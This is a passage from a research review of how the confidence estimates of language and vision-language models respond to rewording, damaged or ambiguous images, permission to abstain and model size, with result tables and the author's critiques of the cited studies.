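| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
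|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Token probability, Platt scaling | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Stated confidence | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Probe on the answer (SAPLMA) | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Probe on the question (P(IK)) | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Robustness and stability were high nearly everywhere, and sensitivity was low. The four estimators left out of the table had sensitivities between 0.03 and 0.07. P(IK), the real counterpart of the simulated estimator that uses only difficulty, had the lowest ECE of these six and a reasonable AUROC, but it cannot distinguish one answer from another.

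Some of the pattern comes from how widely each estimator spreads its scores. Platt scaling keeps the token probabilities in the same order but moves them closer together. This reduced the shortfall from perfect stability from 0.07 to about 0.015 and sensitivity from 0.18 to 0.04, both by a factor of nearly five, without changing the model's knowledge. The same would happen with a larger model whose confidences cluster near 1, so comparisons of model size on these measures need to account for the spread.

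Stated confidence can also be erratic on individual questions even when its average robustness is high. When asked which element has the symbol Ti, the 123-billion-parameter Mistral model answered titanium under all ten instructions, but it stated a confidence of 1 after five of them and 0 after the other five. Stated confidence had an average robustness of 0.986. If the entire shortfall from 1 came from even splits like this one, they would affect about 3% of questions.

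On a question about which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave a confidence of 1 for "convex", which is wrong, and 0 for "concave", which is right. The formula gives this a perfect sensitivity of 1 even though the model favoured the wrong answer, so the direction of the difference matters too.

Xia and colleagues checked whether sensitivity is related to correctness. They compared questions where the two groups of answers were equally right or wrong with questions where one group was right and the other wrong. The sensitivity of P(True) was 0.35 when the groups differed in correctness and 0.23 when they didn't. For stated confidence the figures were 0.089 and 0.084, which suggests that most of its movement had little to do with correctness.

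### Larger text-only models

Robustness, stability and sensitivity improved mildly on average with parameter count, but the trend varied with the estimator and the model family. For stated confidence, robustness and stability generally rose with size, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend. Trends for the other types of estimator were even less consistent. Higher robustness without higher sensitivity could mean that larger models judge their answers more consistently, or that they more consistently write the same high number.

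Few useful size comparisons are possible. Llama appears at only one size, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. In the Mistral family, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models have reasoning training and the 123-billion one does not. This could matter, since the average sensitivity of stated confidence was about 0.03 in the reasoning models and 0.065 in the rest. The remaining comparisons are Qwen2.5 from 14 to 72 billion parameters and OLMo 2 from 7 to 32 billion. Xia and colleagues rescaled the scores within each family before plotting them, so the trend lines do not show whether a typical gain was 0.001 or 0.1.

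Larger models had a clearer advantage when the researchers reworded the question about confidence. In the main experiment, they varied only the earlier instruction to answer, which made robustness easy to achieve. In an additional test, they asked for confidence in seven ways. Some prompts changed the numerical scale, some replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", and two offered thirteen phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", one of them as a lettered list. Robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913. Among the models they examined individually, those with up to 32 billion parameters were less robust than the larger ones, especially with the lettered list.

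That comparison uses correlations between the confidences a model gave under different prompts. A small model that writes 95% almost every time has little variation to correlate, so it can score badly even though its confidence hardly changes. The lettered list also tests whether a model can match letters to phrases.

Rewording the factual question gave the opposite trend in one family. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, measured how far confidence spread across equivalent versions of the same question:

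| Model | Spread, agreement among 16 samples | Spread, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.252 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.280 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.498 | 0.314 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.625 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 3n (about 4B) | 0.677 | 0.123 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.541 | 0.170 |

Among the Llama models, the largest was the least steady by both signals. Among the Gemma models, the larger was steadier by agreement and slightly less steady by stated confidence. The paper states in one place that smaller models are more sensitive to wording and in another that the problem grows with size in Llama. Its figures for Llama support the second statement.

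These results do not directly contradict those of Xia and colleagues, who discarded any rewording that changed the answer. Matta and colleagues kept such cases, so their spread includes changes in the answer. A 1-billion-parameter model whose samples disagree under every wording will also have low agreement throughout, so its agreement can't vary much between wordings. The test used only 35 facts and models from three Llama releases. It shows that we can't safely assume larger models are more robust to wording, but it doesn't establish that they are less robust.

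### Bigger changes of prompt and supplied answers

Token probability looked robust in the experiment by Xia and colleagues partly because their ten instructions were so similar, all asking for a short answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, varied the prompts more. They took answers that five text-only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had already given and computed the token probability of each answer after different prompts.

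Average confidence was 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability, and 0.149 after the question alone. This is probably because a model given only the question often starts a full sentence, which leaves little probability for a one-word reply. Confidence also became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with AUROC falling from 0.757 to 0.568. Most of the effect came from the instruction, and little came from where the answer began.

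Kim and Kang found that the choice of prompt still changed how token probability compared with stated confidence in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. A confidence threshold chosen under one prompt may therefore be wrong under another, whatever the model's size.

Kim and Kang also tested stated confidence by supplying the answer themselves and letting the model write only the probability. This is close to a test of stability and sensitivity, but it also shows whether confidence rises or falls. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than an equally correct alternative. Across all four question sets, they gave a right answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one. The right answer got less confidence than the wrong one in 22% of pairs, and the same in 46%.

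The wording of a correct answer thus affected confidence about twice as much as whether the answer was correct. Confidence did fall for absurd answers, averaging 0.183 when Kim and Kang supplied the answer to a different question. Stated confidence in these models seems to depend more on whether an answer is of a suitable kind than on whether it is correct. The larger models were not given this test, so the effect of size on the results is unknown.

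Even small shifts in confidence can change decisions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model, both on text. Switching between equivalent prompts changed P(True) by 0.043 to 0.084 on average and moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. A system that deferred below 0.8 would have accepted or deferred on those answers depending only on the prompt's wording.

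### What exists for vision-language models

No published study appears to measure the robustness, stability and sensitivity of confidence together across several sizes of a vision-language model. The closest studies of wording measure whether answers change. *PARC* (2025) found that within model families, larger models were more robust to changes in a prompt's text or image. But *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested eight wordings of a question about object color and found that consistency did not simply increase with size. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL matched its answer to the standard question 93% of the time, about the same as three smaller models from other families. The 26-billion-parameter InternVL did so only 80% of the time and was least consistent when the question began with "Can you tell me" or "Describe".

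*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that on questions where a model is confident, it tends to give the same answer after the question is reworded. This does not show that its confidence is also stable, since a model could keep its answer while its confidence fell from 95% to 60%.

Recent evidence also suggests that stated confidence may change little when a model changes its answer. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) asked vision-language models about spatial and physical problems, then pushed back in a second turn, in some cases by repeating the same assertion three times. Many answers changed, but average stated confidence never moved by more than 0.079, and it moved by less than 0.03 in 24 of 30 combinations of model and condition. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Luna very often gave up a correct answer, yet its average confidence rose by 0.033. A user who saw only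 the second answer and its confidence could not tell that the model had reversed itself.

### Confidence and the model's own reasoning

Before it gives an answer, a vision-language model often describes the image and works through the problem. Yang and colleagues tested whether its stated confidence depends on that text. They compared Qwen3-VL at 4 and 8 billion parameters, before and after VL-Calibration, a training method that teaches separate confidence scores for seeing and for reasoning. Confidence was a whole number from 0 to 10, and they computed its expected value from the probabilities of the digits:

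$$\mu=\sum_{c=0}^{10}\frac{c}{10}\,P(c)$$

In one test, Yang and colleagues replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with an alternative and measured how far the probabilities of the eleven numbers shifted. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They counted a divergence of 0.1 or less as almost no change.

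A second test hid the model's own text from it while leaving the answer visible. The score, *TGS-self*, is the expected confidence with the text minus the expected confidence without it. (TGS stands for "trajectory-grounding score", the trajectory being the text that leads up to the confidence.)

For *TGS-pair*, the researchers inserted an error into otherwise good text. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote a correct description and solution for each of about 18,300 problems. A smaller model then changed one observation or one step of reasoning, or a program changed the final answer. The score is the average drop in expected confidence when the error is present:

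$$\text{TGS-pair}=\text{average of }\big(\mu_{\text{good}}-\mu_{\text{bad}}\big)$$

| | 4B | 8B | 4B, trained | 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.432 | 0.402 | 0.116 | 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.764 | 0.768 |
| TGS-self | 0.043 | 0.079 | −0.012 | −0.018 |
| TGS-pair | 0.059 | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.065 |
| Almost no change after a new image description | about 40% | 64–73% | 82–90% | 70–79% |

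Before calibration training, the larger model's confidence responded more to errors. Its TGS-pair was higher on all ten benchmarks, and the 95% intervals for the two models' averages do not overlap (0.076 to 0.091 for the larger model, 0.052 to 0.066 for the smaller). Yet its confidence changed less often when the researchers replaced the image description.

These two results can both hold, despite appearing to conflict, because the replacement descriptions were not supposed to contain errors. The prompt asked for a different description that still matched the image and led to the same answer, so confidence should stay the same. Yang and colleagues treat the lack of change as a sign that confidence ignores the description, but by Xia and colleagues' definitions it is closer to stability. The 8-billion-parameter model's confidence changed more in response to wrong descriptions, reasoning or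 answers and less in response to harmless rewriting, as one would want from a better model. The evidence covers only one doubling of size in one model family.

The responses were still small, with an inserted error lowering the larger model's confidence by only about 8 percentage points on average. This may be partly because the errors were hard to spot, since they typically changed less than 2% of the words. When another 8-billion-parameter model was asked which of two versions contained the error, it picked correctly 72% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors in the description or the reasoning also left the right final answer in place, so a model that checked the answer against the image could reasonably remain confident. Only a wrong final answer clearly calls for lower confidence, and those cases accounted for most of the drop in confidence in the 8-billion-parameter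 models.

TGS-self is harder to interpret, because reading bad reasoning ought to lower a model's confidence. Yang and colleagues treat a positive score as evidence that the model uses its own reasoning, and a negative one as a failure. But if a model is right half the time, and its reasoning raises its confidence by 0.3 for right answers and lowers it by 0.3 for wrong ones, its TGS-self would be zero even though its confidence responds very well to whether the answer is right. The negative scores after training could mean that the reasoning gave the models some cause for doubt. Separate averages for right and wrong answers would show whether this happened.

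Confidence fell slightly as the hidden share of the reasoning grew from none to three quarters, then rose again when all of it was hidden. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence barely depends on their reasoning. Confidence may instead have fallen because text with random gaps looks faulty, while a bare answer beside the image does not.

Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", appeared in 22.5% of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses before calibration training and 57.2% after it. Expected confidence changed by 0.02 or less from just before the doubtful passage to just after it in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one, and it showed no general tendency to fall. In one example, the original model expressed doubt six times, answered wrongly and wrote a confidence of 9 out of 10. A passage that begins with "wait" may correct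 a mistake, so confidence need not fall every time, but it is surprising that the original model's confidence so rarely moved in either direction.

Calibration training affected ECE and AUROC much more than model size did, but it did not make confidence more responsive to errors. The trained models may resemble the simulated estimator that uses only difficulty. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, the 8-billion-parameter model had a higher TGS-pair than the smaller model before training (0.145 against 0.107) but a lower one afterward (0.011 against 0.050).

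## Damaged, ambiguous and unfamiliar images

Damage to an image can change a model's answer, its confidence, or the internal state from which it computes both. These effects do not always occur together. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI vision-language model, what was on a sheep in a photograph. It answered with 95% confidence that there was a tag on the ear. When they added noise to the photograph, it answered, again with 95% confidence, that there was nothing unusual. Because the confidence did not change, a system relying on it would have accepted both answers.

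### Three effects of a changed image

| What can change | After a harmless change, such as a small shift | After damage that hides the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Should stay the same | May change, though abstaining is better than guessing |
| Confidence | Should stay the same | Should fall |
| Internal state | May move | Should move, or the model cannot register the damage |

It is a fault if a model changes its answer because someone moved the picture by a few pixels, but its confidence should vary with the meaning of the answer.

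Only the second row concerns confidence directly, but the answer and the token probabilities come from the same scores. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, define a *margin*, the gap in log-probability between the option a model chooses and its closest competitor:

$$m=\log p(\text{chosen option})-\log p(\text{next best option})$$

With two options, the model's confidence in its answer is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the difference between the two options' scores. If blur reduces the margin from 3 to 1, confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.73 and the answer stays the same. The answer flips only when the margin passes through zero, where confidence is 0.5, so a test that records only answers misses most changes in confidence. Changes in the model's internal state are an even less direct measure of confidence, because they affect it only if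 they change the scores.

### Small changes and larger models

Wani and colleagues tested eight models from three families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mainly on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. They shifted each image sideways by up to 16 pixels, padded or cropped its edges, shrank it slightly and rotated it by 30 degrees. They also printed a phrase such as "Answer is B" on it, always naming an option the model had not chosen. For Qwen3-VL this made 24 altered versions of each image.

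| Model | Accuracy, original images | Answers changed by printed phrase | Images with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.1% | 34.3% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
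| Gemma 3 12B | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |

No family's larger models kept their answers more reliably than its smallest model. The same was true on MMMU's university questions, where the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL changed its answer on 45% of images and the larger Qwen3-VL models changed theirs on 61% to 71%.

The results are less convincing as evidence that larger models are more fragile. The 2- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models were nearly equal on SEED-Bench. The 32-billion model's low accuracy suggests that the scoring method did not suit it, and Wani and colleagues do not rely on that result. For the smallest Qwen3-VL, most of the printed phrase's effect came from the model following the words rather than from visual noise, since a random string of similar length changed only 6.4% of answers and an empty box 4.3%. Larger models may therefore seem more fragile because they are better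 at reading the words.

Gemma 3 is the clearest case of fragility growing with size, because the larger model also changed more answers after plain rotation (25.9% against 17.3%) and sideways shifts (14.5% against 9.7%). However, the Gemma figures are inconsistent. The paper's counts of right and wrong answers imply that the 4-billion-parameter model was right on only 23% of the SEED-Bench questions, not 47%. The flip rates may still be sound because they don't depend on the right answers, but the larger model's supposed gain in accuracy is doubtful.

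A low flip rate can also be a bad sign, because a model that ignores the image and answers from the question alone would never flip. The smallest LLaVA-OneVision model had the steadiest answers in the table, but its accuracy was 33%. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows one case where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the same correct answer at every level of blur. Unless the answer is still visible at the heaviest blur, this suggests that the model guessed correctly.

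Flips can still serve as a confidence signal, because models change their wrong answers more readily than their right ones. From the counts that Wani and colleagues give for the smallest Qwen3-VL, I estimate that shifting the image sideways changed about 4% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, and that rotating it changed about 9% and 17%. The result from one altered image is weak evidence of whether a given answer is right, but combining results from several could give stronger evidence.

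In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) alter the image slightly, keep the question the same, and measure how widely the answers vary in meaning. They report that ordinary sampling understates uncertainty on ambiguous images, because overconfident visual embeddings (the vectors that represent the image) lead the model to repeat the same answer. If so, agreement among samples is a poor confidence signal for ambiguous images, where users most need a good one.

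A model can also keep favoring one answer when it loses visual evidence, rather than moving towards 50% confidence. On POPE's questions about whether an object is present, Wani and colleagues found that the model answered "no" to nearly every question when shown a blank image. Damaging real images also pushed its answers towards "no". Where the model had wrongly reported an object and then changed its answer, the average log-probability gap was about 0.96 in favor of "no", which corresponds to a confidence of roughly 72%. The new answers were correct, but the model reached them by defaulting to "no", which would have produced fairly confident errors if the objects had been present.

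### Movement inside the model

Wani and colleagues also measured how far the model's internal vectors moved when the image changed, and compared this with the typical distance between the vectors of unrelated images. In the smallest Qwen3-VL, shifts and rotations moved the vectors by less than 10% of that typical distance, while the printed phrase moved them by 78%. The 78% comes from vectors averaged over freely written answers, so part of it reflects differences in the answers' wording.

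They conclude that this drift grows with size, but I see little evidence of that when drift is measured as a share of the distance between unrelated images. In Gemma 3, the distance for a shifted image rose from 0.024 at 4 billion parameters to 0.033 at 12 billion, while the distance between unrelated images rose from 0.229 to 0.314. The drift was therefore 10.5% of that distance in both models. The share fell from 20% to 18% for rotation and rose from 18% to 21% for the printed phrase.

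Drift also may not be bad. A model has to represent writing on a photograph in order to detect it, and it has to register that an image is dark before it can lower its confidence for that reason. For confidence to be reliable, the internal state must separate questions the model can answer from those it can't, and the output must reflect that distinction.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested this with pairs of simulated physics videos. In some pairs, one video shows enough to answer the question, while in the other a wall hides the outcome or the clip ends too early, for example before the dice have settled. Other pairs use the same video with one answerable and one unanswerable question. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal states of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL for one kind of pair and tested it on another.

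Its AUROC for telling answerable from unanswerable cases ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, depending on the combination, and the average was about as high when only cases in which the model had wrongly given an answer were used. These numbers are somewhat inflated because the best layer of the network for each combination was chosen by its test result. Still, the model's internal state often contained information that a case was unanswerable, even when the model's answer didn't mention it.

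They then added the direction that separates the two kinds of case to the model's internal state as it wrote. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", this raised abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 54%. Under the ordinary prompt, it had almost no effect (0% to 1%). So the signal can influence this model's output, but whether it does depends largely on the prompt. The Gemma and LLaVA models they tested had similar internal signals, which depended less on the prompt or not at all. They tested each model family at only one size, so the experiments don't show whether larger models have a better warning signal or just make better use of it.

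### Stated confidence as damage increases

Borszukovszki and colleagues measured stated confidence in three closed models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. The companies did not disclose the models' sizes, so the study is mainly of historical interest. It applied noise, blur and JPEG compression at five strengths to 36 photographs with easy questions and 29 with deliberately hard ones. As the damage increased, accuracy fell, confidence fell much less, and ECE rose. The trend was clearest on the hard questions, but with only 29 images, a single accuracy figure can easily be off by 9 percentage points.

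In a separate counting task with 13 questions, the researchers asked each model for a range it was 95% sure contained the right number. Usually, fewer than a quarter of the ranges did. The models often guessed close to the truth but gave a range too narrow to include it.

GPT-4V had the lowest ECE and, on the hard questions, refused to answer far more often than the other two. The refusals may have lowered its ECE, because the researchers left them out of the scores. Suppose a model answers 20 questions with 90% confidence and gets 12 right, for an ECE of 0.30. If it refuses five of the eight it would have got wrong, it is right on 12 of 15 and its ECE falls to 0.10, though its confidence in each remaining answer is still 90%. Refusing in those cases is good behavior, but the lower ECE doesn't mean that the stated confidences are more informative.

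Small open models had the same weakness in 2026. Ferdous found that the stated confidence of a 2-billion-parameter model hardly changed even in near darkness. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four open models with blurred images and misleading documents in the prompt. Their accuracy fell from 92–95% on clean inputs to 41–60%, with an ECE of 0.156–0.303. A model's mean confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and that sum was at most about 0.81 for these models. Their confidence therefore probably fell too, but not enough to match accuracy. InternVL3 was the most accurate under these conditions, but Qwen2-VL had a lower ECE. The models come from different families, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

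### Permission to abstain

Some images fit none of the categories in the question, such as a photograph of a teapot when a model must choose among ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, tested whether models reject such images when the prompt lets them answer "unknown". They mixed 1,800 photographs that fit the ten categories with 1,200 that did not. In a second test, they mixed 1,000 real electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity) with 500 random line drawings and asked models to label each image "normal", "abnormal" or "unknown".

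Their results can roughly separate the effect of a newer model generation from the effect of a larger model, because they include both Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 at 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 at three sizes. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Model | Unfitting photographs rejected, label only | After step-by-step reasoning | After a caption | Real ECGs rejected |
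|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 21.5% | 75.7% | 91.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.9% | 78.2% | 72.5% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% | 96.7% | 97.2% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 76% |

On photographs, both larger size and the newer model generation helped, though the benefit of the newer generation depended on the prompt. When the models could write only a label, the newer 7-billion-parameter model rejected 62 percentage points more of the unfitting photographs than the older one, but when they described the image first, the difference was less than 6 points. Much of the older model's difficulty apparently came from having to judge an image without writing anything first. Within Qwen2.5, larger size helped under all three prompts, though with reasoning or a caption nearly all of the gain came between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

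On ECGs the pattern broke down. The 72-billion-parameter model rejected every random drawing but also about three quarters of the real traces, and the older Qwen2 made almost no mistakes. Wang and Nalisnick call this over-rejection. I'm not sure that it is. Their prompt told the models to answer "unknown" for anything they could not classify as normal or abnormal, as well as for anything that did not look like an ECG. A general-purpose model that can't read ECGs should then reject most of them. The scores count every rejected ECG as an error and don't check whether the smaller models' diagnoses were right, so the apparent winner may have been guessing. (The 72-billion-parameter model also ran in quantized form.)

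Letting models abstain worked well on damaged photographs of familiar things. When Wang and Nalisnick added noise to the images, models that had permission to abstain rejected more of them as the noise increased and were nearly always right about the rest. Accuracy fell with added noise when the models didn't have this permission, although the larger ones still sometimes declined to answer if an image was very noisy.

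The models also sorted 5,000 telescope images of galaxies into four shapes, with volunteers' disagreement about each image as the measure of its ambiguity. Accuracy fell as disagreement rose, and letting the models answer "unknown" barely helped. Some of the fall is unavoidable because the "right" label is less certain when volunteers disagree. But the models' confidence, measured by agreement among sampled answers, stayed flat as disagreement rose. The variety of their captions also stayed flat, although it had risen with damage on ordinary photographs. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models lack the knowledge of galaxies needed to detect the ambiguity. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (2026), the journal version of the paper, keeps these conclusions.

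Newer models still answer when they should not. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, blurred single labels in scientific charts so that nobody could recover them from the context, then asked about them. Qwen3-VL reported the problem in 7% of cases at both 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, and in 15% at 235 billion. The 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it is less surprising that it did no better than the 8-billion model. With 228 charts, the rise to 15% is probably real, but it is much smaller than the difference between two leading closed models. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it could not read the label in 71% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 8%, although the two described intact charts about equally well.

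Explicit permission to abstain may increase abstention more in larger models. In Pramono and colleagues' tests on physics videos, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL abstained on 28% of the unanswerable cases under the ordinary prompt, and a larger Qwen3-VL abstained on 38%. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", these rates rose to 39% and 66%. The smaller model also began to abstain on 9% of the answerable cases, compared with 3% for the larger model. The larger model received up to 25 frames per video and the smaller one 16, which may account for some of the difference.

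### Misleading cues

A clear image can also mislead a model if its background suggests the wrong answer. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) measured the accuracy, but not the confidence, of 194 public CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters.

The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars. On CelebA and UrbanCars, the researchers scored each model on the group of images where it did worst. The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the misleading cue. The UrbanCars task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a nearby object can be misleading, as when a pickup truck stands in a city street beside a traffic light. With a different set of prompts, the UrbanCars correlation was 0.19, so the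 link with size may be weak rather than absent.

To rule out differences in training data, Sarridis and colleagues also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the network changed. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of them. On UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 percentage points. The changes were erratic. In one SigLIP2 series, for example, accuracy on the worst group fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as the models grew.

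Nobody measured confidence here, but the 34.4% accuracy sets a lower limit on the model's overconfidence. In a choice between two options, the probability of the chosen one is at least 0.5, so the model's mean confidence on that group of images must have exceeded its accuracy by at least 15.6 percentage points. The smallest model in the series, however, could have been well calibrated on its own worst group.

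## Vision encoder, training and recalibration

Most of the added size in a family's larger models is in the language model. The larger models therefore learn more about what images tend to contain, but they usually get almost the same information about the image they are given, which could make them more confident without making them more accurate. Training and recalibration have often changed confidence more, with model size fixed, than a tenfold increase in parameters has.

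### Which parts grow

| Family | Models | Vision encoder | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 2B, 7B, 72B | 675M | 1.5B, 7B, 72B |
| Qwen3-VL | 2B, 4B | 300M | 2B, 4B |
| Qwen3-VL | 8B, 32B | 400M | 8B, 32B |
| InternVL3 | 1B, 2B, 8B, 14B | 300M | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 14B |
| InternVL3 | 38B, 78B | 6B | 32B, 72B |
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B, 27B | 417M | 4B, 12B, 27B |

*Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) reports that the Qwen2-VL encoder has about 675 million parameters, which is nearly a third of the smallest model and less than 1% of the largest. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2024) lists the language model as Qwen2-1.5B in the smallest and Qwen2-72B in the largest. Gemma 3 is the best family for isolating the effect of size, because all its models share one encoder whose weights stay frozen during training, according to *On the Limits of Scale* (2026).

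InternVL3 is the exception. Its language models are versions of Qwen2.5 (*InternVL3*, 2025), but its encoder also seems to grow with model size. Its encoder sizes in the table are inferred from the generations before and after it, InternVL2.5 (*Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models*, 2024) and InternVL3.5. Both pair their smaller models with a 300-million-parameter encoder and their 38-billion-parameter model with one about twenty times as large.

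Encoders of equal size can have different weights. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes a first stage that trains only the connector, followed by stages that train all the parts together on about two trillion tokens. An encoder trained alongside a stronger language model may therefore end up somewhat different.

Comparing InternVL3.5 with Qwen3-VL gives a rough test of whether a larger vision encoder improves confidence estimates, because both families build on Qwen3 language models. Seifi and colleagues tested each family at 8 billion parameters and at the next size up, 38 billion for InternVL3.5 and 32 billion for Qwen3-VL. Between those sizes, the encoder grew about twentyfold in InternVL3.5 but stayed at 400 million parameters in Qwen3-VL. Yet in both families, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points and the AUROC of P(True) by 0.03. The two families were trained differently, which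 could hide an effect of the encoder, but the results show no sign of a large effect.

In the medical tests by Byun and colleagues, InternVL3 became slightly less overconfident between 8 and 38 billion parameters, excluding the test set on which the larger model's accuracy collapsed. The vision encoder also grows between these two sizes, so the larger language model may not be the reason.

A larger encoder also does not guarantee better answers. *On the Limits of Scale* examines 375 cases of inverse scaling, in which a larger vision-language model does worse than a smaller one from the same family. In 46 of them, from Gemma 3 and Molmo 2, only the language model differed in size. In another 50, all from InternVL3.5, the larger model did worse despite its much larger encoder.

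Image resolution may matter more than the encoder's parameter count. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) attached different encoders to the same language model. An encoder with about 400 million parameters and images 384 pixels wide averaged 54.49 over eleven benchmarks, while one with about 300 million parameters and images 512 pixels wide averaged 54.47. A version of the larger encoder for 256-pixel images averaged only 51.40, and it scored 37.8 for reading text in pictures, compared with 46.6 for the 384-pixel version. These are accuracy results, but they suggest that the increase from 300 to 400 million encoder parameters within Qwen3-VL is unlikely to explain much about confidence.

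### Confidence without a clear view

When a picture leaves room for doubt, a model has to combine it with what its training has taught it to expect. Probability theory gives the ideal way to do this. For a banana that is either yellow or green,

$$\frac{P(\text{yellow}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{green}\mid\text{image})}=\frac{P(\text{yellow})}{P(\text{green})}\times\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{yellow})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{green})}$$

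Suppose the question alone makes yellow 19 times as likely as green, and a blurred photograph favors green by 4 to 1. The combined odds are 19 to 4, or an 83% probability of yellow. A larger language model may favor yellow more strongly from the question alone, say by 99 to 1. The same photograph would then give odds of 99 to 4, or a 96% probability of yellow. If a clear photograph favored green by 1,000 to 1, both models would answer green.

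The prior-knowledge hypothesis is that a larger language model has stronger priors, so it can be more confident when the vision encoder captures the image poorly. If 99% of bananas in ordinary photographs are yellow, 96% confidence that a banana is yellow is about right on average. Such confidence becomes a fault if the priors are stronger than the facts justify, or if the model relies on them when the answer should come from the image.

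There is good evidence that vision-language models can stay confident without the image they are asked about. Xiao and colleagues removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual math problems, which left too little information to answer the questions. The average stated confidence of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fell from 0.93 with the images to 0.70 without them. The test covered only one model size, so it cannot show whether a larger language model makes the problem worse.

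An older study, *Unveiling Uncertainty*, comes closer to testing the effect of size, comparing LLaVA-1.5 at 7 and 13 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning. LLaVA's training keeps the vision encoder frozen. The first stage adjusts only the connector, and the second adjusts the connector and the language model, using example instructions about images.

One experiment replaced images with accurate descriptions by GPT-4V. Before fine-tuning, both LLaVA models had much higher token probabilities when given the description than when given the image. After fine-tuning, the difference was slight. The encoder was frozen, so the added confidence on images must have come from the connector and the language model. Confidence still depended partly on the image, since noisier images lowered it.

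The table gives the results for MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before fine-tuning | 0.542 | 0.448 | −0.094 | 0.118 |
| 7B, after | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.016 | 0.075 |
| 13B, before fine-tuning | 0.636 | 0.423 | −0.213 | 0.235 |
| 13B, after | 0.741 | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.101 |

After fine-tuning, the two models were equally accurate, but the one with the larger language model was 8 percentage points more confident, as the hypothesis predicts. Fine-tuning had raised that model's confidence by 41 points but its accuracy by only 11.

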